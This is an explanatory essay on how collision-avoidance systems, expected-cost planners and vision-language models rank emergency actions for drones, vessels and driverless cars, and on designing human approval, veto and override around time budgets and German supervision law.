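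These rules work well in most encounters. The same review cites estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and respond to its advice. But rules are hard to maintain. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) reports that engineers built the TCAS logic by hand over many years, and that the justification for some of its rules has been lost.

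Rules can also fail when people don't behave as the designers expected. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one aircraft to climb and another to descend. The pilot of the first aircraft followed a controller's instructions to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) states that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the other aircraft, but its logic did not allow this. Engineers later changed the logic for this situation.

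Fixed rules suit systems that face few situations, each with an obvious best response. They also suit a fallback that must work when the planner fails.

### Safety limits first, mission value second

A planner can instead discard every action whose risk exceeds a limit and choose the most valuable of the rest. With a 3% limit on the chance of failure, the pipeline drone can't continue, and returning is the most valuable of the three remaining actions. A 2% limit also rules out returning, so the planner chooses the surveyed field.

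This method suits operations in which a regulator or operator has set a maximum risk to people, because it never exceeds that limit for the sake of the mission. But the planner ignores differences in risk below the limit. At 3%, it prefers returning even though failure is more than three times as likely as on the way to the field. The designer also has to decide what the planner does when no action meets the limit, and the natural choice is the least dangerous action.

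Nagarajan and colleagues suggest comparing plans by the goals they achieve and the landing sites they keep within reach. If two plans achieve every goal, the planner ranks the one with more reachable sites higher. This is a sensible way to break a tie, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether a drone should give up a delivery to keep another landing site within reach.

The safest path can leave a drone far from its destination. *PRREACH* (2025) simulates flights after three types of fault and compares a standard controller with one designed to reduce the risk of hitting a person or building. For every type of fault, the second controller lowered that risk, but the drone finished farther from its target.

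### Lowest expected cost

To compare risk and mission value directly, a planner can calculate each action's expected cost:

expected cost of action a = K(a) + the sum over all outcomes i of P(i | a) × L(i)

K(a) is the cost of the action if nothing goes wrong, P(i | a) is the probability that the action leads to bad outcome i, and L(i) is the cost of that outcome. The pipeline drone has one bad outcome, a motor failure. If the chance of failure stays at a constant rate λ for t minutes, the formula becomes

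K(a) + 1,000 × (1 − e^(−λt))

The table below gives the result for two failure rates:

| Action | Expected cost at 0.5% a minute | Expected cost at 0.05% a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 58.2 | 6.0 |
| Return to base | 29.7 | 7.5 |
| Land in the surveyed field | 20.5 | 13.7 |
| Land at once | 34.5 | 33.1 |

At the higher rate, the best action is to land in the field. At the lower rate it is to continue, because the small reduction in risk no longer pays for the lost inspection. Comparing the actions in pairs shows where the order changes:

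| Chance of failure per minute | Action with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|
| Below 0.07% | Continue |
| 0.07% to 0.23% | Return to base |
| 0.23% to 1.7% | Land in the surveyed field |
| Above 1.7% | Land at once |

The proposal should therefore show the estimated failure rate as well as the preferred action. It could read: "Land in the surveyed field. The estimated chance of failure is 0.5% a minute; below 0.23%, returning is better." A pilot who knows that this motor's temperature sensor reads high then has a reason to return to base instead. Without the estimate, the pilot can only trust the ranking or reject it.

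If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true rate is between about 0.17% and 1.5%, and the best action could be either returning to base or landing in the field. Landing in the field is only two units worse than returning if the rate is 0.17%, but returning is 42 units worse than landing in the field if the rate is 1.5%. Landing in the field is therefore the safer choice unless the pilot has good evidence that the rate is low.

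Expected cost works well when the actions differ in kind and the planner has time to estimate their consequences. It depends on probabilities, which for a new aircraft may be little better than guesses. Assuming a constant failure rate also understates the risk from a hot motor, which is more likely to fail the longer it runs. Time spent waiting for approval counts as time in the air.

### A table calculated in advance

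A collision avoidance system must choose an action every second, but encounters differ in only a few measurements. Engineers can therefore calculate the expected penalty for every action in every situation before the flight and store the results in a table. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the successor to TCAS, works this way. According to *ACAS X*, a page from the computing centre MGHPCC, the family includes Xa for airliners, Xu for large drones, sXu for small drones and Xr for helicopters and air taxis.

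*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists the seven values ACAS Xu uses to choose its horizontal advice: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The advice is either a weak or strong turn to one side or "clear of conflict". The vertical advice has 16 possible instructions besides "clear of conflict", according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

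The table holds a value Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes Q as the expected return from taking the action. Written as a cost to minimise, it is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + the sum over all next situations s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × the lowest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′. A near collision has a large cost. Giving, strengthening or reversing advice has a small cost, so the system doesn't disturb pilots without a reason.

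The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an instruction to climb carries a penalty of 1 (invented figures). If climbing leads to a near collision 2% of the time and giving no advice leads to one 5% of the time, the expected penalty is 1 + 20 = 21 for climbing and 50 for no advice. Climbing is better, so the computer uses 21 as the value of this situation when it calculates the penalties one step earlier. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that the whole calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

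During the flight, the system doesn't know exactly where the other aircraft is. It gives each possible situation a probability b(s) and chooses the action with the lowest value of

the sum over all situations s of b(s) × Q(s, a), plus any extra cost for action a

The extra cost covers rules that are hard to build into the table, such as a ban on descending near the ground. In the following invented example, the other aircraft may be slightly above or slightly below:

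| Action | Cost if it is above | Cost if it is below | Weighted cost, 60% above | Weighted cost, 90% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 80 | 10 | 52 | 73 |
| Descend | 10 | 80 | 38 | 17 |
| No advice yet | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

At 60%, waiting is best. If later measurements raise the probability to 90%, the system advises a descent. ACAS X also waits when two aircraft are at nearly the same height and it isn't clear which will end up above the other. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS doesn't delay its advice this way.

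A system may give no advice even when there is danger. When it is too late for any manoeuvre to work, advice carries a penalty and has no benefit, so giving none has the lowest expected penalty. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) describes this problem in a system based on an early ACAS X prototype, which tended to advise "clear of conflict" when a near collision was unavoidable. The remedy was to treat any time remaining below six seconds as six seconds when choosing the advice. A designer who ranks actions by expected penalty should check for such cases, because a pilot could easily take silence as reassurance.

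Costs are also easier to combine than instructions when there are several aircraft. If the best response to one aircraft is a left turn and to another a right turn, the two instructions don't show which matters more. ACAS X finds each action's highest cost across all the aircraft and picks the action for which that cost is lowest. Suppose there is an aircraft on each side, and turning towards either costs 90, turning away costs 10 and flying straight costs 40. Each turn has a highest cost of 90, so the drone should fly straight. If the aircraft on the left is farther away and turning towards it costs only 35, a left turn becomes the best choice.

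In early simulations, ACAS X roughly halved the risk of a near collision compared with TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues give the improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another, while their risk ratios (0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS) imply about 46%. ACAS X also cut alerts from 42,079 to 18,598 among aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart in height. But it gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, because the model used to compute its table did not include these approaches.

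The method suits decisions that recur in much the same form, have few variables and leave only seconds to act. The pipeline drone's choice depends on its battery, the wind, the available landing sites and what is on the ground, so a full table would become too large. *A Novel MDP Decomposition Framework for Scalable UAV Mission Planning* (2025) applies the same kind of mathematics to missions, with four broad actions: pursuing a goal, getting a repair, recharging and evading a threat. It doesn't explicitly model how long these actions take, so it couldn't account for the difference between a 90-second flight to a field and a five-minute flight home. A table also can't include actions that its designers didn't foresee, which is one reason for the interest in language and vision models.

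### Can one scale cover every kind of harm?

Ranking actions by total harm requires measuring very different harms in the same unit. The 33 units for landing at once combine the trouble of fetching the drone with the risk of hitting someone, and a reviewer who sees only the total can't tell how much each contributes. Whoever set the figure also decided how much risk to a stranger is acceptable to finish an inspection, and critics can fairly object that this treats a moral choice as an engineering setting. The operator benefits from the inspection, but the person under the drone gains nothing from it and had no say in the decision.

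Defenders can reply that every method makes this choice. Sending the drone home whenever it has enough battery means accepting some risk to people along the route, and a 3% limit allows more risk than a 2% limit. A written cost is easier to question than a preference implied by a rule. This is a fair answer, but people can question the cost only if they are allowed to see it.

ACAS X's developers spent 15 months tuning it, alternating between measuring its performance and adjusting its logic. Designers can also ask the people concerned how to balance safety against smooth operation. Katz and colleagues recommend "preference elicitation", a set of techniques for inferring the balance people want. They suggest consulting groups such as the FAA, a European air traffic programme, potential vendors and pilots' associations. Their examples don't include passengers or people on the ground, so these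 groups would depend on the regulator to represent them.

Another answer is to measure some harms separately. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) gives safety its own decision-maker, with separate measures for the risk of deaths, damage to property and noise, so a shorter route can't cancel out a risk to pedestrians in a single total. Someone still has to choose when the measures conflict, but they can see what they are giving up.

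People can often disagree about the exact figure and still choose the same action. At a failure rate of 0.5% a minute, landing in the surveyed field has the lowest expected cost for any motor-failure cost between 465 and 3,350 units. Someone who would halve the figure of 1,000 and someone who would triple it would both choose the field. The planner can calculate this range and show it. If reasonable values fall on both sides of either limit, the reviewer should know that the ranking depends on a value judgement.

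The planner for a drone that flies over people should probably set a firm limit on the risk to them and rank the actions within that limit by expected cost. This would rule out landing in a crowded car park, however valuable the drone. If every action exceeds the limit, the planner should list the one least dangerous to people first and warn the reviewer that none meets the limit.

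## Using language and vision models to choose an action

Conventional ranking methods compare quantities that engineers chose in advance, such as distance, battery charge and the chance of a motor failure. Suppose the pipeline drone is heading for its surveyed field, but someone has since put up a sign there warning of blasting. A person who read the sign would not land there, but a planner that checks only slope and obstacles would, because the ground is still flat and empty.

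Vision-language models, which are AI systems trained on large collections of images and text, can sometimes interpret such a scene. They can answer questions about a picture in words, which lets them respond to hazards that no engineer wrote a rule for and give a reason for the response. But their response time isn't guaranteed, they may answer the same question differently when asked again, and their stated confidence may not match how often they are right.

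Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a language and vision model with simpler software in *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing*. A fast image-sorting program picks out possible landing areas, and the model then looks for hazards such as crowds and temporary structures.

### Choosing a path for a harbour vessel

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested a similar division of work on a five-metre research vessel in Norway. Their system acts between an alert and the moment a remote operator takes over. The IMO's draft code for autonomous ships would require a vessel in trouble to enter a preset fallback state, notify the operator and allow an override at any time. The vessel could not change its voyage plan without approval. The system therefore picks only one short manoeuvre:

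1. Software divides the camera image into water and everything else.
2. It generates straight paths ahead of the bow and projects them onto the image.
3. It keeps a path only if every visible point is on water and at least 40 pixels from anything that is not.
4. It selects up to 15 widely spaced paths and numbers them. Zero means holding position.
5. The model receives the numbered image. It returns short descriptions of what it sees, why that matters and what to do, followed by a path number and a confidence value between 0 and 1.
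6. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

If the model's answer is late or invalid, or no path passes the check, the vessel holds position and notifies the operator.

The check in step 3 ensures that a path crosses water, but it can't distinguish clear water from water with a diver under it, so avoiding the diver depends on the model. The 40-pixel margin covers fewer metres close to the vessel than far away, so it is narrowest where the vessel would hit something first. Because the camera faces forward, the list never includes backing away.

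### What the models recognised

The team collected 40 harbour scenes, with ten each of a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real. The researchers added the fires and signs to photographs with an AI image editor. They tried 21 model configurations, calling each three times per scene, and a separate model scored the descriptions against answers written by people:

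awareness = 0.5 × hazard + 0.25 × implication + 0.25 × action

These five configurations gave the best trade-off between awareness and delay. GPT-5 has a setting for how much reasoning it does before answering.

| Model | Awareness | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.830 | 5.7 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.833 | 7.1 s |
| GPT-5, low | 0.845 | 17.2 s |
| GPT-5, medium | 0.866 | 30.0 s |
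| GPT-5, high | 0.866 | 59.2 s |

Waiting ten times as long improved the score by less than 0.04. Scores also varied widely by hazard, which the averages don't show. All five configurations scored above 0.96 on fires, but none of the 21 scored above 0.615 on the diver's flag, which they often mistook for an ordinary buoy or marker. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

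The scoring model was GPT-5 on its low setting, which was also one of the models being tested and might favour answers like its own. *EMBGuard* (2026) provides some support for this kind of scoring. It compared an older model's judgements of 100 hazard descriptions with people's and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreements arose because the model read the descriptions too literally. For example, it treated a tea towel across a microwave door and a sponge inside the door as different hazards, while people saw the same obstruction. The paper still advises against relying on such scoring where safety is critical.

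### Agreement with human judgement

In the second experiment, at least 11 people rated the paths in each scene. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it. Each model configuration chose by majority vote over three calls, and held position if there was no majority. Christensen and colleagues compared the choices with simple rules that ignore what the scene means. The table converts their percentages for the best configuration and the two strongest rules into numbers of scenes:

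| Acceptable choices, out of 10 scenes | GPT-5, low | Always hold position | Always take the rightmost path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Warning sign | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Diver's flag | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Total, out of 40 | 27 | 18 | 20 |

The model's lead comes entirely from the edited images. In the 20 scenes with real hazards, the rightmost path was acceptable 14 times and the model's choice 11 times. But the model picked one of the paths raters liked most in six of those scenes, compared with one for the rightmost-path rule and three for holding position.

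With so few scenes, the overall lead is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 52% to 80% for the model and 35% to 65% for the rightmost-path rule. The researchers also picked the best of 21 configurations using the same scenes they used to report its score, so its lead would probably shrink on new scenes.

A model can describe a situation well and still choose actions poorly. GPT-4.1's awareness score was close to the best, but in every category its results match those of always holding position, so it probably held position nearly every time. The prompt encouraged this by telling models to prefer holding when uncertain. Urging them to pick a path instead cut the best configuration's acceptable choices from 68% to 59%.

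### Simulated fires and five runs on the water

The third experiment simulated the vessel's movement in the ten fire scenes. After 60 seconds on the model's chosen path, the vessel was on average 3.5 metres farther from the fire, while keeping its course brought it 4.3 metres closer. More than half of the average gain came from one scene, where the distance increased by 19.5 metres; the average for the other nine was about 1.7 metres. The simulation assumed that the fire stayed still, and it excluded the model's delay by counting the 60 seconds from when the vessel moved.

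The sea trial consisted of five runs with a diver's flag. A person raised the alert by hand, GPT-5 on its medium setting took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and the vessel began to follow it. An operator then took over with a joystick and steered to the dock. All five runs ended without a collision.

The trial shows that the parts work together on a real vessel, but it doesn't measure safety. A system that failed in 45% of runs would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time, and an operator in this trial could also have corrected a bad choice. Several participants said they were unsure whether the vessel was acting or only suggesting an action.

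The trial didn't test detection either, because a person raised the alerts. In a separate check, the team's alerting software flagged all ten edited hazards, but also about 4% of 100 normal images. It can check an image every one or two seconds, so if the checks were independent, it would raise a false alert every 25 to 50 seconds on average. Consecutive images look alike, so the false alerts would probably come in clusters, but the rate would still have to be much lower before one operator could supervise several vessels.

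### Restricting a planner or flying the aircraft

A model can also influence an action without choosing it. *LLM-Land* (Cai, Wu and Zhou, 2025) uses models to define areas that a landing drone must avoid, and a conventional planner to calculate the flight path. One model turns the camera image into a caption. A small language model then uses the caption and stored safety data to output whether the obstacle can move and the minimum safe height. The planner excludes the unsafe region from its search for a path.

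The researchers simulated 50 landings for each method, with a person moving unpredictably nearby. A landing succeeded if the drone touched down within half a metre of its target and never came within a metre of the person.

| Method | Successful landings |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 34% |
| Planner and language model, without the safety data | 6% |
| Planner and language model, with the safety data | 96% |

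Without the safety data, the language model made the planner worse, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the model's inconsistent answers. A model can therefore do harm even when it has no direct control, because a wrong value can leave a dangerous path open or block a safe one. In a second set of simulations, the complete system landed successfully in 74% of attempts in a town and 80% at a forest edge.

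The results show the value of the safety data more clearly than that of the language model. The safety data already lists kinds of obstacle with their safe heights, so the model mainly has to find the right entry and copy two values. An ordinary object detector with a lookup table might do as well, but the team did not test one. The team also reports an indoor demonstration with a real drone, which flew over a seated manikin and landed. The language model ran on a laptop on the ground.

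At the other extreme, a model could fly the whole mission. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) sets out five steps towards this. At the first level, the model only extracts details such as the start, destination and stops from a pilot's request. It then also plans the route, the detailed path and the executable trajectory. At the fifth level, it runs the mission by calling other software, but it still does not move the control surfaces directly.

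Their own system is at the first level, because they consider current models too limited for safety-critical flight. The drawback is that if a pilot mentions that a delivery is urgent medicine, the model passes on nothing about the urgency unless the designers told it to look for that.

A model that controls an aircraft step by step can also build on its own mistakes. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models did better in simulated radio exchanges when they received the true record of the conversation than when they continued from their own earlier messages. The paper recommends keeping current models outside the control loop and using them for jobs such as drafting routine messages. The harbour system avoids a chain of errors by choosing only once, but it can't correct its choice if the scene changes.

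For the pipeline drone, the safer use of a model is to have it remove the field with the blasting sign from the planner's list, and to let the reviewer restore the field if the model is wrong.

### Delay, inconsistency and confidence

An average delay is a poor basis for a deadline because delays can vary with the type of emergency. In the harbour tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro took an average of 21 seconds for fires but 77 seconds for people in the water. Even a constant 30-second delay would exceed the 25-second detect-and-avoid warning. Short delays can matter too. The fastest model in LLM-Land took about 1.5 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about two metres, twice the drone's safety buffer.

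Designers can reduce the effect of a model's delays by leaving stabilisation and steering to conventional software. *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) reports that with this arrangement, the model's slow answers did not directly destabilise the drone. The system still needs a time limit for each answer and a fallback action if the model misses it. For a drone with a hot motor, that action shouldn't be hovering.

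The fastest model in the same tests answered in 0.7 seconds but was rarely usable, because only 1.4% of its answers had the required format. Software can automatically reject badly formatted answers, but not those with the right format and the wrong content. Another model gave answers in the required format 99.5% of the time but completed only 80% of its missions.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer can reduce random errors. If a hypothetical model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, at least two of three answers will be right about 78% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time, such as taking a diver's flag for a buoy, so a unanimous answer can still be wrong.

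The confidence value does not solve this problem. Christensen and colleagues' software prompts the model for a confidence value but doesn't use it to choose the action, and the researchers report no test of its accuracy. A designer could test it by checking whether about 90% of the choices given with 90% confidence were acceptable. Without such a test, a control room shouldn't use the value to decide which proposals to approve automatically.

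### Severity grades and action choices compared with people's

Inconsistent answers can also change an alert's severity level. *From Cloud to Edge* (2026) compared a model's severity grades for 38 potholes with a consensus of human annotators. The grades matched 55% of the time, for a kappa of 0.321. In a separate run the model changed eight of the 38 grades, and kappa rose to 0.479. Pairs of human annotators averaged 0.453, so the model looked worse than a typical person in one run and slightly better in the other. (The comparison is loose, because the people were compared with each other and not with the consensus.)

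Comparing a model with simple rules helps show whether the model adds anything. *SAFARI* (2026) covers hazard analysis under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. A few fixed rules graded severity better than 12 of 18 language model configurations. They also beat 13 at judging how well people could avoid the harm, but lost to all 18 at judging how often a situation would arise. The best configuration on each measure beat the rules, so the choice of model matters a lot.

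*CAPSafe* (2026) reports more favourable results. The study averaged two models' severity scores for hazards facing robots, then asked people to compare 30 pairs of hazards. People agreed with the models' order in 93.3% of cases. However, the hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, and it is easier to say which of two hazards is worse than to assign one to the right level. A model might therefore be useful for ordering a list of alerts even if it can't yet be trusted to set their deadlines.

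Tests of action choice also give mixed results. In *MM-UAVBench* (2025), which uses scenes from low-flying drones, people averaged 80.4% and the best model 54.6%. The gap was wider in the three planning tasks, where people scored 78–86%, that model 26–49% and random guessing 23–28%. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) reports that the best language model scored 83.55% on UAVBench, another set of drone questions, while smaller models clustered near 70%. The leading score is therefore a poor guide to how well a small model running on the drone would perform.

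### What a written rationale shows

In one of the sea trials, the model's output described a blue and white flag on a buoy to starboard and warned of possible divers. It recommended that the vessel "proceed mid-channel left of buoy, slow speed", and selected path 11. The model generated both the explanation and the choice of path. A plausible explanation doesn't prove that the flag determined the path, though an operator could easily take it as the reason.

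The text may matter. The harbour system asks for the description before the path number, so the description can influence the choice, because language models generate an answer in order and each part can affect the next. Christensen and colleagues also found that when a model recognised the hazard, its text was specific enough to be useful to an operator. Hua and colleagues say that their system's written justifications enhance trust, though that helps only if the justifications are right.

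Other results show that a model can write sensible advice without understanding the scene. Among the quarter of harbour answers with the lowest awareness scores, hazard recognition averaged 0.16 but the recommended actions averaged 0.33. Some advised the vessel to slow down or keep clear without identifying what to avoid. The air traffic study found a similar gap between wording and judgement. A sample transcript made eight of the nine models sound more like the human controller but did not improve the scores a separate model gave their answers.

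A more direct test would be to edit the flag out of the image and ask the model again. If it still chose path 11 in repeated calls, the flag probably had little influence on the choice. Researchers could also change something missing from the rationale, such as the position of a dock, and see whether the model chose a different path. Christensen and colleagues did not run these tests.

A reviewer can still check the claims in the rationale. If the camera shows no flag, the reviewer has a good reason to reject the proposal. If the flag is there and path 11 passes to the left of the buoy, the description fits the scene and the path fits the advice. The reviewer must also look for other hazards, because the rationale may omit some, such as a swimmer beyond the buoy.

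## Deciding who approves and how long to wait

A reviewer needs time to compare a written rationale with the camera picture, and the vehicle may not be able to wait that long. Before making a system wait for approval, a designer has to check whether the reviewer can answer soon enough to be useful, then weigh what the reviewer might add against the danger of waiting.

### A time budget for two alerts

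A time budget compares the time left before harm with the time needed to prevent it:

spare time = time until harm − time to alert, understand, decide, transmit and manoeuvre

If the result is negative, a design that waits for approval will fail even when the reviewer makes the right choice.

The table applies this to the corrective and warning alerts of a detect-and-avoid system, which come 55 and 25 seconds before the drone is due to lose well clear. The call to the controller takes 15 seconds, the top of the range in the research that Fern and colleagues cite. The drone turns 30 degrees at 3 degrees a second, and the example assumes it stays well clear if it finishes the turn in time. The other figures are invented.

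| Step | Corrective alert | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm and display the alert | 2 s | 2 s |
| Understand the situation | 5 s | 3 s |
| Decide and enter a command | 7 s | 5 s |
| Call the controller | 15 s | 0 s |
| Transmit the command | 1 s | 1 s |
| Turn | 10 s | 10 s |
| Total | 40 s | 21 s |
| Time available | 55 s | 25 s |
| Spare time | 15 s | 4 s |

A pilot who calls the controller after a warning needs 36 seconds, 11 more than are available. A pilot whose aircraft turns slowly can also run out of time. At 1.5 degrees a second, the turn takes 20 seconds, which leaves the pilot two seconds instead of eight to understand the warning and decide what to do.

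Those eight seconds are close to the average for the best group in NASA's test of the warning level, so some pilots will need longer. With four seconds to spare, any pilot who takes more than 12 seconds is too late. A designer should budget for a slow response, such as the time within which 95% of pilots send a command. Measuring that time as a whole is better than adding up a slow time for each step. If a pilot is slow at each of three steps one time in 20, and the delays are independent, all three will be slow in only one of every 8,000 alerts.

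The radio link usually takes up a small share of the time budget. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports on the remote assistants of seven US companies that run self-driving vehicles. Among the companies that gave figures, the average one-way delay ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and one company gave a worst case of 500. A clearer display that saves the reviewer two seconds would therefore help more than a faster network. However, a link that drops out altogether can use up the whole budget.

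The budget also sets the reviewer's deadline. Of the 25 seconds in the warning example, the alert takes the first two, and transmission and the turn take the last 11. That leaves the pilot 12 seconds to answer, so the on-screen countdown should start at 12, not 25.

### Choosing approval, veto or override

Even when there is time for approval, it may not be the best arrangement. The designer also has to ask whether a wrong action by the vehicle would be worse than no action.

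| Arrangement | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A slow reviewer can still answer in time, waiting does little harm, and the action is costly or hard to undo | Giving up a delivery because the drop site is blocked |
| Veto | The reviewer has time to object, but silence would leave the vehicle in danger | Turning for the surveyed field with a hot motor |
| Action first, with override | Harm would come before most reviewers could answer | A last-moment turn away from another aircraft |

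A veto is useful only if the system gives people enough time to use it. If pilots need eight seconds on average to respond and the system waits for five, most objections will arrive after the action has started. At that point the pilot is overriding the action, even if the manual calls it a veto.

Stopping an action halfway can be worse than finishing it, so the designer has to specify what an override does at each stage. If a robotaxi has moved into the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry when its assistant presses "stop", stopping there would leave it facing traffic. The button could hold the car in place if it hasn't yet left its lane, and after that make it complete the pass and then pull over.

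Whether a system should wait for approval can change as time runs out. It could ask the pilot to approve a turn at the corrective alert, then make the turn itself if the alert becomes a warning and the pilot hasn't answered. The pilot would need advance notice of that change, or they might command a left turn just as the drone begins a right one.

### What a minute's wait is worth

Waiting for a reviewer may not be worthwhile even when the reviewer has enough time to answer. In the earlier example, the pipeline drone's motor had a 0.5% chance of failing in each minute, and a failure meant a loss of 1,000 units. Each minute in the air therefore adds an expected loss of about 5 units.

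Suppose the pilot has a 10% chance of finding an action 40 units better than the planner's (these figures are also invented). For example, the pilot may know about blasting near the surveyed field, which raises the real penalty for landing there to about 70, against 30 for returning to base. On average, the review gains 10% of 40, or 4 units, but a one-minute wait loses 5, so the drone does better to act at once.

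For short waits, the general rule is that waiting pays when

p × G > λ × L × t

Here p is the chance that the reviewer finds a better action, G is how much better it is, λ is the chance of failure per minute, L is the loss from a failure and t is the wait in minutes. The drone's break-even wait is 48 seconds. If the failure rate could be three times higher or lower than the estimate, the break-even wait could be anywhere from 16 seconds to 2.4 minutes, so a designer who doesn't trust the estimate should choose a short wait.

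The rule assumes that reviewers never make things worse. If the pilot also has a 5% chance of replacing a good proposal with one 20 units worse, the review gains only 3 units and the break-even point falls to 36 seconds.

The pilot's chance of finding something better also depends on how long the pilot has to look. Most of the benefit may come early, because a glance at the map reveals the obvious mistakes:

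| Wait | Chance of finding a better action | Gain from review | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 6% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 40 s | 9% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 60 s | 10% | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

With these invented figures, a 20-second wait is the best of the three, although pilots would catch more mistakes in a full minute. An operator could estimate the second column by giving pilots faulty proposals in a simulator and recording when they notice the fault.

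The calculation changes if the drone can wait over empty ground, where a failure might mean a loss of 200 units instead of 1,000. Waiting there for a minute means a loss of 1 unit, so the same one-minute review leaves the operator 3 units better off, as long as the drone doesn't have to fly far to get there.

The drone could also fly towards the field while the pilot considers the proposal. If the pilot agrees, the wait adds no flight time because the drone had to make that flight anyway. If the pilot chooses the base after a minute and the base is in the opposite direction, the drone has flown two unnecessary minutes, a loss of 10 units. With a 10% chance of that, the average loss is 1 unit and the review again gains 3. Before a planner asks for approval, it should therefore look for a first move that is useful if it gets the most likely answer and easy to reverse if it gets another.

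### Choosing a fallback action

A system that waits for approval needs a fallback action that the vehicle can perform without the reviewer, the radio link or the part that has failed. The fallback must still be possible when the deadline passes. A drone that can reach the surveyed field when it sends the proposal may be unable to reach it a minute later, so the software should keep updating the fallback while it waits.

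A pilot may not respond because they are busy or the link is down, so silence doesn't show that the proposal was wrong. If the expected loss is still 20.5 for the field and 34.5 for landing at once, the drone should normally go to the field. A rejection suggests that the pilot has information missing from the planner, so the drone should drop the field and take the next-best action. Software that treats silence and rejection the same way would either land in a field the pilot has ruled out or avoid a good one for no reason.

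Silence shouldn't count as approval when an action is acceptable only if a person has checked something the vehicle can't. For example, a driverless car that proposes crossing a solid line to pass a lorry has to stay where it is until someone approves.

Staying put or stopping is a common fallback for cars, but it isn't always safe. A car may stop on a level crossing, in a tunnel filling with smoke or across the exit of a fire station. Suppose a car with a dirty sensor has a 0.3% chance of a collision if it drives on slowly to a lay-by. If it stops in its lane, it has a 0.1% chance of being hit in each minute, or about 1% in total if a recovery crew takes ten minutes to arrive. Stopping at once is then about three times as dangerous as driving on. The designer has to count the risk over the whole time the vehicle will stand there.

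### What German law requires of the vehicle and the supervisor

Germany has put this exchange between vehicle and reviewer into law. Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the federal government's online text of the Road Traffic Act, includes amendments up to May 2026. Section 1d defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate a vehicle during operation and release manoeuvres for it. Its definition of the minimal-risk condition is stricter than SAE's "stable, stopped condition" because the vehicle must stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights.

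Section 1e lists what the vehicle must be able to do, and section 1f lists the supervisor's duties:

| Situation | Vehicle | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law | Enters the minimal-risk condition, proposes manoeuvres and sends data for judging them | Assesses the proposal and releases it if the conditions below hold |
| The vehicle cannot manage the driving task for some other reason | May ask for a manoeuvre, then carries it out by itself | Specifies a manoeuvre |
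| The supervisor's manoeuvre would endanger people | Does not carry it out; enters the minimal-risk condition | Contacts the passengers at once and takes any steps needed to protect traffic |
| The vehicle reaches a system limit or the edge of its approved area, or has a fault that impairs its driving | Enters the minimal-risk condition | As above |
| The radio link breaks, or an intruder gains access to it | Enters the minimal-risk condition | As above |
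| The supervisor or a passenger deactivates the vehicle | Enters the minimal-risk condition | As above |

Suppose a driverless shuttle meets a broken-down lorry on a road with a solid centre line. It can't pass without breaking the law, so it stops in a safe place, proposes crossing the line and sends the supervisor its data. Under section 1f, the supervisor must release the manoeuvre if it doesn't endanger traffic and the data are good enough to judge the situation. If the lorry hides the oncoming lane from every camera, the data aren't good enough, and the supervisor has no duty to release the manoeuvre.

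The shuttle stops before requesting approval and stays stopped unless the supervisor gives it. If the shuttle has found a good place to stop, the supervisor can take longer to decide than the pilot of a drone with a hot motor.

In the table's second case, the supervisor chooses the manoeuvre instead of judging a proposed one. For example, if the software can't interpret temporary lane markings, the supervisor may tell the vehicle which lane to take. The Act requires the vehicle to request a decision with "sufficient" time in reserve but doesn't specify how many seconds, so the manufacturer still needs a time budget.

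The vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies, and must not carry out one that would endanger people in traffic or nearby. This clause does not cover a manoeuvre that would only scrape a parked car, although the Act separately requires a system designed to avoid and reduce damage.

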